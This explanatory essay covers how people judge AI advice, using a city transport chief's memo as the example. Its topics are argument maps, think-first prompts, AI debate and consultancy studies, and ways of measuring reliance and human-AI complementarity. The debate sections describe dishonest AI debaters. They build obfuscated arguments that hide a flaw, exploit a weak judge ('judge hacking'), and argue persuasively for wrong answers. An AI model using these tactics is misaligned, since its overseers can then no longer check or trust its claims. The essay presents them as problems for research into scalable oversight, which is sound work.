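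The 204 participants got either verbal problems, such as working out the order of seven objects from clues, or visual ones, where they had to find the missing figure in a grid of shapes. Each person solved 15 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's reasoning, and then decided whether to change their answer. The AI's reasoning led to a wrong answer in five of the 15 problems.

On hard verbal problems, people with maps followed the AI's wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often than people with text (p = 0.002). They also replaced a wrong answer with the right one about 18 points more often. Maps made no clear difference on easy verbal problems. On visual problems, maps made judgement worse at both levels of difficulty. People with maps rejected right answers on these problems about 19 points more often and corrected wrong ones about 23 points less often.

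On hard verbal problems, the share of decisions in which people rightly accepted or rejected the AI's answer was only about 6 percentage points higher with maps, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.064). The AI was right on six of the ten hard problems, so maps probably led people to reject some correct answers as well as wrong ones. Maps reduced over-reliance mainly among people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, and these were also the people whom maps made more suspicious of correct answers.

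People preferred the format that worked less well for them. On verbal problems, they found maps more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual problems, they rated maps more engaging and helpful, and spent about 28 seconds on each problem instead of 37. A city that chose its display based on what staff liked could easily choose the less effective one.

The researchers propose that a diagram helps when its structure matches the problem's. In a verbal puzzle, each box can hold one step and each arrow one inference, so a reader can find the step that fails. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn shapes into statements and then compare those statements with the picture. The tidy map may also have made people feel they had checked the reasoning when they hadn't. This fits the results, including the shorter times, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

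These results are more encouraging for maps than Dwyer's, in which readers of ready-made maps understood an argument no better than readers of prose. But Graphionale's participants had to decide whether the reasoning was sound, and puzzles suit that task unusually well because every fact is in the question and one answer is correct. The head of transport, by contrast, has no answer key and doesn't know whether the file is complete.

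The mistakes may also have been easier to see than real ones. When the researchers checked the quality of the maps beforehand, they made flawed examples by having GPT-5.4 justify a randomly chosen wrong answer. In the verbal examples, the usual fault was a false inference from true premises, which a map shows clearly. A map would show the problem with the copied newspaper report less clearly, because two boxes with the same source can look like two separate reasons.

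### Making people think first

Everyone in Graphionale's trial had to answer before seeing the AI's reasoning. Researchers call measures like this cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt the habit of accepting a suggestion without thinking.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, after waiting 30 seconds, or if they clicked a button.

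| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The three measures worked about equally well, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. Overall accuracy was almost the same with the measures (57%) as without them (56%), which suggests that people who stopped to think also passed up some good suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is another reason to be wary of satisfaction surveys.

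Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a trial with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who didn't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also cites work in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but seeing the whole solution worked even better. So making people do more of the work doesn't always help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the measures to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

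An assistant can also make people think by asking questions. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got an explanation from an AI that was always right, and others got the same kind of information phrased as a question. For the memo, the question might be, "If crashes fell after the limit, does it follow that the limit caused the fall?"

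People who got questions from the AI were better at spotting flawed statements than people who got explanations, even though the explanations were always right. The researchers' lab, the MIT Media Lab, reports that questions also made people keener to check further sources. But someone who had simply become more suspicious of everything would also catch more flawed statements. The result is also limited because the AI was always right, and a question from a mistaken AI could direct people to the wrong part of an argument.

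More recent studies test whether people learn anything from an AI that they can use without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people talked to a persuasive AI that gave them facts and were then tested on new examples of misinformation. The conversations corrected false beliefs but built no lasting skill at telling true from false. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that showed how the AI's reasoning differed from a likely human answer. People who saw these improved their own decision-making more than people who got ordinary explanations, with no loss of accuracy.

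The head of transport has already written down her answer, so an assistant wouldn't have to guess it. It could reply, "You gave the police count the most weight, but the hospital figures fell by much less." Others want to go further and build a "reflection machine" that questions the decision-maker about her reasons and the AI's advice. *Questions* (2025) classifies questions for such a machine, but the classification is a design idea, not evidence that the machine works.

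### Choosing a display

No experiment has tested all of these choices together, or on a decision like the head of transport's. The rules below are reasonable starting points, and some are based on a single study.

| Rule | Evidence for it | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the source passage beside the claim, where the reader can see it without following a link | Quotations raised accuracy without causing over-reliance (Jain and colleagues), and people found documents the most useful part of the display (Warren and colleagues) | Online workers checking factual claims. The gain in accuracy was on sentences where the AI was unsure, and it disappeared with practice |
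| Hide the AI's verdict and reasoning until the reader has answered | People followed fewer wrong suggestions when they had to answer first, wait or click (Buçinca and colleagues) | Meal photographs and a simulated AI. Similar measures failed for psychiatric risk |
| Use confidence to choose what people check, and don't show it beside the verdict | Sending people the low-confidence cases raised accuracy, while showing a verdict with confidence caused over-reliance (Jain and colleagues) | An AI whose confidence was a good guide to its accuracy |
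| Use a map for a long argument in words, but not for evidence in a picture | Maps reduced over-reliance on hard verbal problems and did harm on visual ones (*Graphionale*) | Puzzles with one right answer, where people had already answered once |
| Ask a question when the reader can work out the answer | Questions helped people spot flawed logic better than explanations did (Danry and colleagues) | Short statements and an AI that was always right |
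| Test the display again as readers gain experience, and go by their mistakes, not their preferences | The fullest display made no clear difference overall at first, but lowered accuracy once people had practised (Jain and colleagues), and people preferred the less useful format (*Graphionale*) | Fact-checking and puzzles, both with known answers |

For the question about the bridge, the head of transport's screen would open with the two traffic passages side by side and an empty field for her answer. After answering, she could open the assistant's reasoning as a small map, with each box next to its source. If the file included a street plan for the traffic count, the assistant should mark the counting points on it. Graphionale's participants asked for similar markings on the visual puzzles, though nobody has tested whether they help.

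To retest the display, the city would need questions with known answers. An officer could take old memos whose figures the city has since corrected, give staff the original versions with the assistant's output, and count how many errors they catch with each display.

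## Letting AI systems argue opposite sides

A single assistant drawing a balanced map of the memo has no incentive to attack its own draft. It may list the bridge closure as an objection and answer it in half a sentence. The head of transport could instead ask one AI system to argue that the limit cut injury crashes in the centre by 40%, and another to argue that it didn't. Each has to win, so each has a reason to look for the other's weakest premise. The second system might first challenge the inference from fewer recorded crashes to fewer actual crashes, which a single assistant could easily leave unexamined.

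### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Their game has five steps:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
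5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy on its opponent.

In their example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading before Bob's last reply would have chosen Alaska. The systems follow one path through all the possible arguments rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. If both argue well, the result of that path is evidence about the rest.

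A short debate can in principle settle a very large question. Suppose a database holds 1,024 crash records, and one system claims that speeding played a part in 400 of them. A second system disputes the figure. The first system gives a figure for each half of the database, and the second picks the half whose figure it disputes. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds only one record is left, which the judge can read. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. It works only if the second system can tell which half contains the mistake.

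The idea depends on the assumption that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A true claim should be easier to defend than a false one, because the false one will eventually conflict with something the judge can check. They present this assumption as a question for experiments. They also point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody shows the judge the coin.

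Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer that the researchers assign to it, right or wrong. This stands in for relying on a single adviser whose honesty the judge can't check. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran the two procedures like this:

| Stage | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
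| Before | The judge gives an answer and a confidence rating | The same |
| Round 1 | Each debater makes its case, then the judge can question either | The consultant makes its case, then the judge asks questions |
| Round 2 | The debaters respond to each other and to the judge | The consultant answers the questions |
| Round 3 | The debaters respond again | The consultant gives its final evidence |
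| After | The judge answers again, with a confidence rating and reasons | The same |

### Judges with strong beliefs

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who already have firm views. They screened 650 people and kept 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

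| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, and the smaller gap could be chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that it works better for people with mainstream views. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate, and even that difference between the groups isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13).

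Consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time after hearing a correct consultant, while judges who started out right abandoned their answer about half the time after hearing an incorrect one. Across all sessions, judges were right 84% of the time after a correct consultant and 37% of the time after an incorrect one.

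The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong, which in this experiment was about half the time. At these rates, a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would have done better than debate. That figure is rough, because people might treat a more reliable consultant differently. Still, the study supports debate mainly for someone who has little idea whether her assistant is right.

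Debate also gave judges a better sense of how sure to be than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so the consultancy group would have scored better by always saying 50%.

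### Judges on unfamiliar ground

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater and less familiar topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. They collected 507 human judgements across five experiments, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy.

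In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement was that it funded research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable. The debater defending the true statement cited Concorde, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges could read the debate but not ask questions.

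| Procedure | Sample | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The judges' starting accuracy was 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, because of how the study was designed. Carro and colleagues made sure that about half the judges held a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and wrote each false statement to fit that belief. Only 20% of the judges with a false belief started with the right answer, compared with 62% of the others. The starting figure therefore doesn't measure how well people judge such questions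 in general, and it left the judges plenty of room to improve.

The improvement from debate is fairly convincing, since 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one after reading it and 4 switched the other way (p = 0.028). In consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. But with 92 people, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than a coin toss, or than the consultancy group's 48.8%.

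Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. If so, a debate about one premise could help a decider judge the next. The evidence doesn't establish this, because those 89 people answered one question before the debate and a different one afterwards, and the second may have been easier. Their final score was not significantly above chance. It was close to the score of people who answered the question they had read about, but the data are compatible with a gap of 13 to 15 points in either direction.

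The voting groups never met; Carro and colleagues formed them afterwards from people who had read the same debate. Arithmetic explains most of the benefit of voting. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, the majority will be right 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 35% of the time. So voting helps if a debate has brought most readers to the right answer, and does harm otherwise. Weighting the votes by confidence brought only two more of the 72 groups to the right answer. In a separate experiment, people who discussed the debate in a chat room after reading it became no more accurate (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). If the head of transport asks three colleagues to read the two cases, she should collect their answers before they talk.

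Using another AI system to judge the debate would be cheaper, but AI judges had mixed results. Most of the larger models could already answer many of the questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. When the panel consisted of copies of one model, a judge in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues got better results with GPT-4o judges that imitated their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, but that advantage may not hold for other models or topics.

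### Where debate can fail

A skilled debater might win with a false claim. If the same model argues both sides, its general skill should roughly cancel out, but the judge's weaknesses can still affect the result. A judge impressed by precise figures, for example, will favour whichever side has more of them. Carro and colleagues call exploiting such weaknesses judge hacking. They cite work in which AI debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Neither of the human studies trained its debaters to win, so neither shows how people would cope with debaters that had practised on thousands of judges.

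The judge also has to be able to follow the argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats an earlier suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, and notes that finding out who is above it requires experiments with people. The head of transport could test for differences in the models' skill by having two different models debate twice, swapping sides the second time. If the same model persuades her both times, she is probably responding to the model rather than the evidence.

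A long argument can also hide its flaw. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe experiments from around 2020 in which people debated physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument:

1. Start with an answer that may be false.
2. Choose a supporting statement that is probably true if the answer is true, and has about an even chance of being true if it is false.
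3. Argue that the statement is true and that the answer follows from it.
4. Do the same for the supporting statement, and keep going.

If the answer is false, some of these statements will be false too, but neither debater knows which. Suppose the argument has 200 necessary steps and one is wrong. A judge with time to check ten steps has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. The honest opponent can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of the same length. The halving procedure fails too, because the opponent doesn't know which half contains the mistake.

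Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive several flaws. A map helps because it shows which reasons are separate and which steps must all hold. Researchers have since proposed a form of debate that is meant to reduce the problem, but Carro and colleagues list it as theoretical work. The problem matters less for the memo, where an officer can check every link in the map, than it would for a traffic model with thousands of assumptions.

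Barnes and Christiano did find remedies for simpler tricks. For example, a debater can make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. To prevent this, they save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, and the opponent can question that copy. If the debater wrote that "traffic fell", the opponent could ask the copy whether that meant all traffic or only through traffic. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it couldn't tailor its answer to what came after.

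Two well-written cases can also make a settled question look open. In both human studies, some people started out right and ended up wrong. Among those who started out right, this happened to 4 of 38 people in Carro and colleagues' debate group and about 13% of the mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' study. Debate still helped overall because many others started out wrong, and 35% to 43% of them switched to the right answer. If people always switched at these rates, debate would lower accuracy whenever more than about three quarters of readers started out right. Both studies give nearly the same figure, though the rates surely vary by question. The head of transport therefore shouldn't ask for a debate about whether the police count fell from 50 to 30, since she can look that up.

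### An AI teammate that disagrees

Two full cases take time to read, and a group may get some of the benefit from a single AI member that disagrees. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 212 people in 92 groups of three. Some groups were all human. In the others, GPT-5 secretly played the third member and was either supportive or contrarian. The contrarian version challenged suggestions, interrupted agreement and insisted on its own view. Each group had ten minutes to rank twelve items by usefulness after a plane crash in a freezing forest.

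Everyone ranked the items alone before and after the discussion. The error score adds up how far each item was from its place in an expert ranking. A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores about 48 on average. People scored 46 before the discussion.

| Group | Average error after the discussion |
|---|---|
| Three people | 43.2 |
| Two people and a supportive AI | 37.3 |
| Two people and a contrarian AI | 32.5 |

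Compared with all-human groups, the contrarian AI reduced the error by 9.7 points (p < 0.001) after adjustment for starting scores and differences in how people took part. The supportive AI reduced it by 3.9 points, which could be chance (p = 0.06).

Dissent changed what people wrote about, but it didn't make them write more or share the talking more evenly. In groups with the contrarian AI, challenges more often came soon after new ideas, and people more often moved between bare claims and claims with reasons. In groups with the supportive AI, requests for other people's views more often went together with attempts to combine them. However, the 3,160 messages that Yan and colleagues coded appear to include the AI's own, so some of the extra conflict may come from what the contrarian AI wrote.

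It is also unclear whether disagreement caused the better rankings. The expert ranking comes from a textbook published in 1987, and GPT-5 may well have known it. A teammate that insists on its own view will pass on more of what it knows than one that agrees with everybody. Correctly applying a principle to the situation predicted a better ranking, but giving reasons more often did not. This fits the idea that the content of the objections mattered more than whether anyone objected.

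Fewer than three in ten people recognised the AI, so the study doesn't show how a group would treat a contrarian it knew was an AI. Staff might find such an AI easier to ignore. A city shouldn't hide an AI among its officers, but it could openly ask an assistant to object to the leading explanation in a meeting and cite a page in the file for each objection.

### When to ask for two cases

At 11 minutes each, debates on the memo's four main assumptions would take about three quarters of an hour. Debate is most worth the time when a question has two clear answers, the decider is unsure which is right, a mistake would be serious, and both sides have access to the evidence that could settle it. It is particularly useful when the debaters have read something the judge hasn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see in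 full, and debate beat consultancy. A decider with a thousand-page file is in a similar position to those judges. The head of transport has read her short file herself, so she should expect to gain less.

She should also ask for replies, since Jain and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy when they displayed two opposing cases without them. She should word the question to allow a third answer. "Was it the limit or the bridge closure?" would exclude the possibility that the police recorded a smaller share of crashes, whereas "Did the limit cut injury crashes by 40%?" lets the opposing side use any explanation it can find.

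A debate covers only one path through the arguments, and the decider needs the others as well. An officer can merge the two cases into one map:

1. Put the disputed claim at the top, once.
2. Give each statement a box and combine duplicates, so that evidence both sides cite counts once.
3. Attach each objection to the premise, link or claim that it attacks.
4. Mark the statements that both sides accept, but check the important ones anyway, because two copies of a model can share a mistake.
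5. Mark objections that nobody answered.
6. Add anything from the file that neither side used.

For the claim about the limit, the result might look like this:

- The limit cut injury crashes in the centre by 40%. (Disputed)
  - Police recorded 50 injury crashes in the year before the limit and 30 in its first year. (Both sides accept this)
    - Objection to the link: crashes in the comparison district fell by a quarter without a limit.
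      - Reply: a fall from 48 to 36 could be chance.
    - Objection to the link: a bridge closure removed a fifth of through traffic.
      - Reply: another page in the file gives traffic volume as unchanged.
    - Objection to the link: the number of people treated in hospital fell only from 42 to 40, so the police may have recorded a smaller share of crashes. (No reply)

The last objection doesn't win just because nobody answered it. The system defending the limit may have had no answer, or it may have reached its word limit while arguing about the bridge. Another round wouldn't help much, because the file has no page on how the police record crashes for either system to quote, so the head of transport will have to ask the police.

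## Measuring whether the person and the AI do better together

The head of transport can't tell from one memo whether the assistant improves her decisions, because she never sees what she would have decided without it. To find out, the city needs a set of questions with known answers, such as whether a passage from an old file really supports the box that cites it. It should then compare how the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together score on those questions. The person and the AI show complementarity only if they score higher together than either does alone.

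Leaving out the AI's own score can make a poor arrangement look like a success. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In an experiment with the same design, other participants classified pictures of birds with an AI that was also right 73% of the time. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination did better than either the people or the AI alone, which is called complementarity.

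When a person has to make the decision anyway, as the head of transport does, it still matters whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. The pair might also be a better choice than the AI alone, even with a lower average score, if the person catches a few disastrous mistakes. The city should therefore count serious errors separately.

People can't answer a question unaided once they have seen the AI's answer, so one solution is to record their own answer first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, and 20 used a procedure of this kind. But Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, so the result may not hold in an office where staff see the AI's answer straight away. The city could instead randomly assign staff to work with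 or without the assistant.

### Counting when people follow the AI

Three fractions describe how well people choose between accepting and rejecting the AI's answers:

- Over-reliance is the number of wrong AI answers the person accepts, divided by all the wrong AI answers.
- Under-reliance is the number of right AI answers the person rejects, divided by all the right AI answers.
- Appropriate reliance is the number of right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected, divided by all the AI's answers.

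Suppose the head of transport answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an assistant that is right on 80 of them. She rejects 8 of the 80 right answers, so her under-reliance is 10%, and accepts 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so her over-reliance is 60%. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, so the pair scores 72 + 8 = 80. This is no better than the AI alone, because she corrected 8 of its errors but also rejected 8 of its right answers. If each question took her three minutes, she spent five hours on this.

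Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* recommends reporting the three scores and what each extra minute of human time adds. In this case, the extra time would add nothing, at least in accuracy.

The 60% is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 78%, because it comes from only 20 wrong answers. The city would need over 90 wrong answers to narrow that to about ten points either way, which would take around 460 questions at the AI's current accuracy. A more accurate AI would require even more questions, because it would make fewer mistakes for people to catch.

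Even a sizeable gain could be luck. Suppose she had corrected 12 errors and changed 4 right answers to wrong ones, for a score of 88. If her rejections were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 8% of the time.

These fractions don't show whether the AI influenced her. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the point that a person who agrees with an AI may simply have reached the same answer independently. Her first answers would settle this. Suppose they were as follows:

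| Her first answer | The AI's answer | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

She got 70 questions right on her own, so without the AI's own score for comparison, the assistant would have appeared to add ten points. Of the 12 wrong answers she accepted, 10 were mistakes she had already made, and the AI changed her answer from right to wrong only twice.

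Researchers have separate measures for cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of her mistakes that she corrected when the AI was right (12 ÷ 20, or 60%). Relative self-reliance is the share of her right answers that she kept when the AI was wrong (8 ÷ 10, or 80%).

By this account she trusted the AI too little, which seems to contradict an over-reliance of 60%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual fractions often produce this contradiction. Its measure uses only the questions where the person and the AI disagree, and compares how often the person follows the AI with how often an ideally rational person would. Here, she and the AI disagreed on 30 questions, and she followed it on 14. Someone who could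 always tell which answer was better would have followed it on 20 and scored 90 overall.

Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall into two parts. If she had still followed the AI only 14 times, but each time on a question it got right, the pair would have scored 84. So she lost six points by following it too rarely and four by following it on the wrong questions. (Instead of 90, they use a fairer ceiling, the best score anyone could expect with the information available at the time.) Telling her how accurate the AI is might fix the first problem, while the second requires better evidence or more careful reading.

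None of these measures shows why she accepted an answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that measures based on results can't distinguish someone who had good reasons to follow the AI from someone who followed it blindly. A record of which sources she opened would help tell these cases apart.

### When following more looks like judging better

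In practice, people's rejections can do much more harm than in the 100-question example. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall advice. Others also saw separate assessments (one based on the car's photographs, one on its specifications), written explanations, or both.

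Participants rejected the AI's advice about 30% of the time, and in doing so they changed a right answer to a wrong one about twice as often as the reverse. They were right 62% to 67% of the time, depending on what they saw. Every group would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

The group with the most information scored highest because it agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. Compared with people who saw only the overall advice, this group accepted more of the right answers (77% against 68%) but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (35% against 44%). At these rates, the extra information would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time. A city that sees its person-AI pairs improve should therefore check both rates before it concludes that staff have become better judges.

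### What the experiments found overall

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to pool experiments comparing people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all the AI systems they covered are now obsolete. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

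The average hides large differences:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. That would explain the results for birds and hotel reviews, but it is still a hypothesis. As models improve, the AI will more often be better than the person at the task, so if the pattern persists, pairs will more often do worse than the AI alone.

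Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. In nearly all the experiments, the AI advised on the whole task and a person made the final decision. Only three assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. The analysis found an overall loss, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it found no effect in either direction when restricted to work from 2022 and 2023.

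Newer AI hasn't removed the problem, however. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report an update that covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than without it (by 0.53), but pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (by 0.35). That loss is larger than in the earlier analysis, but this doesn't establish that pairs now do worse than before, since the ranges of uncertainty overlap and removing outliers reduces the loss to 0.20.

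Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update include a score for the AI working alone, so most experiments on working with generative AI still can't show whether the pair did better than the AI alone. Comparing the pair with the better of the person or the AI working alone is also slightly biased against pairs, because in a small experiment the higher of two measured scores may be higher only by chance.

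The most useful change is to how people and AI share the work. Pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. But it fits Jain and colleagues' result, in which sending people only the AI's low-confidence cases helped raise accuracy to 91.3%. For that to work, the AI must be more confident when it's right than when it's wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each correct 66% of the time. When the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones well, people using it were more likely to do better than either they or the AI did alone.

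Rishub Jain has since left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) describes Sampura Research, the nonprofit he started with Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee. Sampura has about $11 million in funding and pledges. Jain and Jacob plan to build a "judge", a system that assesses whether an AI's behaviour is correct and safe. The judge might ask a person when its AI component is unsure. A public leaderboard would compare such hybrids with AI-only judges and human reviewers.

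Jain and Jacob accept that AI alone may be the best judge. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objects that the industry already relies too much on general benchmarks and should test systems for particular uses. Her objection is fair in the city's case, because a hybrid that is good at spotting a misbehaving AI could still be poor at checking a memo about crashes.

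### Testing without an answer key

Nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions the head of transport works on. Asking her staff won't settle whether the assistant helps, since participants in *Graphionale* preferred the format that worked less well for them. The city has better ways to find out, though each has limitations.

An officer can plant faults in some of the maps that colleagues have carefully checked, for example by moving a figure to the wrong year or entering the newspaper report as independent evidence. The officer leaves the others unchanged, so that false alarms show up too. Some staff then review the maps alone, others review them with the assistant, and the assistant also reviews them by itself.

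Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults and also find 7 real ones, they have probably found about 70% of the real faults, which leaves about three. This assumes that real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they may well be harder. Teo and colleagues' system, for instance, did much better on planted contradictions than on papers that authors had withdrawn. An officer also can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of, and staff may read more carefully when they know it is a test.

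The faults shouldn't be too easy to find. If the assistant alone catches 98 out of 100, a person can catch at most two more. Manifund's *Human AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm* describes a 2026 project to build test sets, partly by tampering with existing material, on which people and AI each score below 70% alone. Hard sets like these show where working together could help, but the city would also need ordinary cases to measure how much it usually helps.

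The city can ask a colleague to map a live memo without seeing the assistant's map or the head of transport's notes. This is a good way to find omissions, because a reader who has seen the assistant's map may never notice what it leaves out. But careful mappers can draw the same argument differently, so a difference isn't necessarily a mistake. The colleague also works from the same file, so they won't discover that police recording practices changed if no page mentions it.

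If the city has several maps, it can measure how often they agree about each link. High agreement suggests that the method is consistent, but not that it is accurate. Suppose two mappers are each right about 80% of the possible links. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68% of the links (0.8² + 0.2²). If they make the same mistakes, they will agree on every link but still be right about only 80%. Shared mistakes are a particular danger when the mappers are two copies of one model.

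People tend to overlook that two assessments can agree and both be wrong. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars in their study so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two assessments agreed. Yet when people could see that the assessments agreed, they rejected only 25% of the wrong answers, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the overall advice. *AutoAnalysis* has a related problem, because AI agents chose the studies and extracted the figures. An AI from a different company agreed with 90% of a sample of the first screening decisions, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish accuracy, since different models can make similar errors.

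Later outcomes are more independent evidence, but they arrive slowly. If the council extends the limit, the city can compare crashes on residential streets with a forecast that the head of transport wrote down beforehand. One result is weak evidence about her judgement, because an icy winter can cause more crashes even if her recommendation was sound. Over dozens of recommendations, the city could compare the accuracy of forecasts made with and without the assistant. It would still learn only about the options it chose, so if the council doesn't extend the limit, nobody will find out how many crashes the extension would have prevented.

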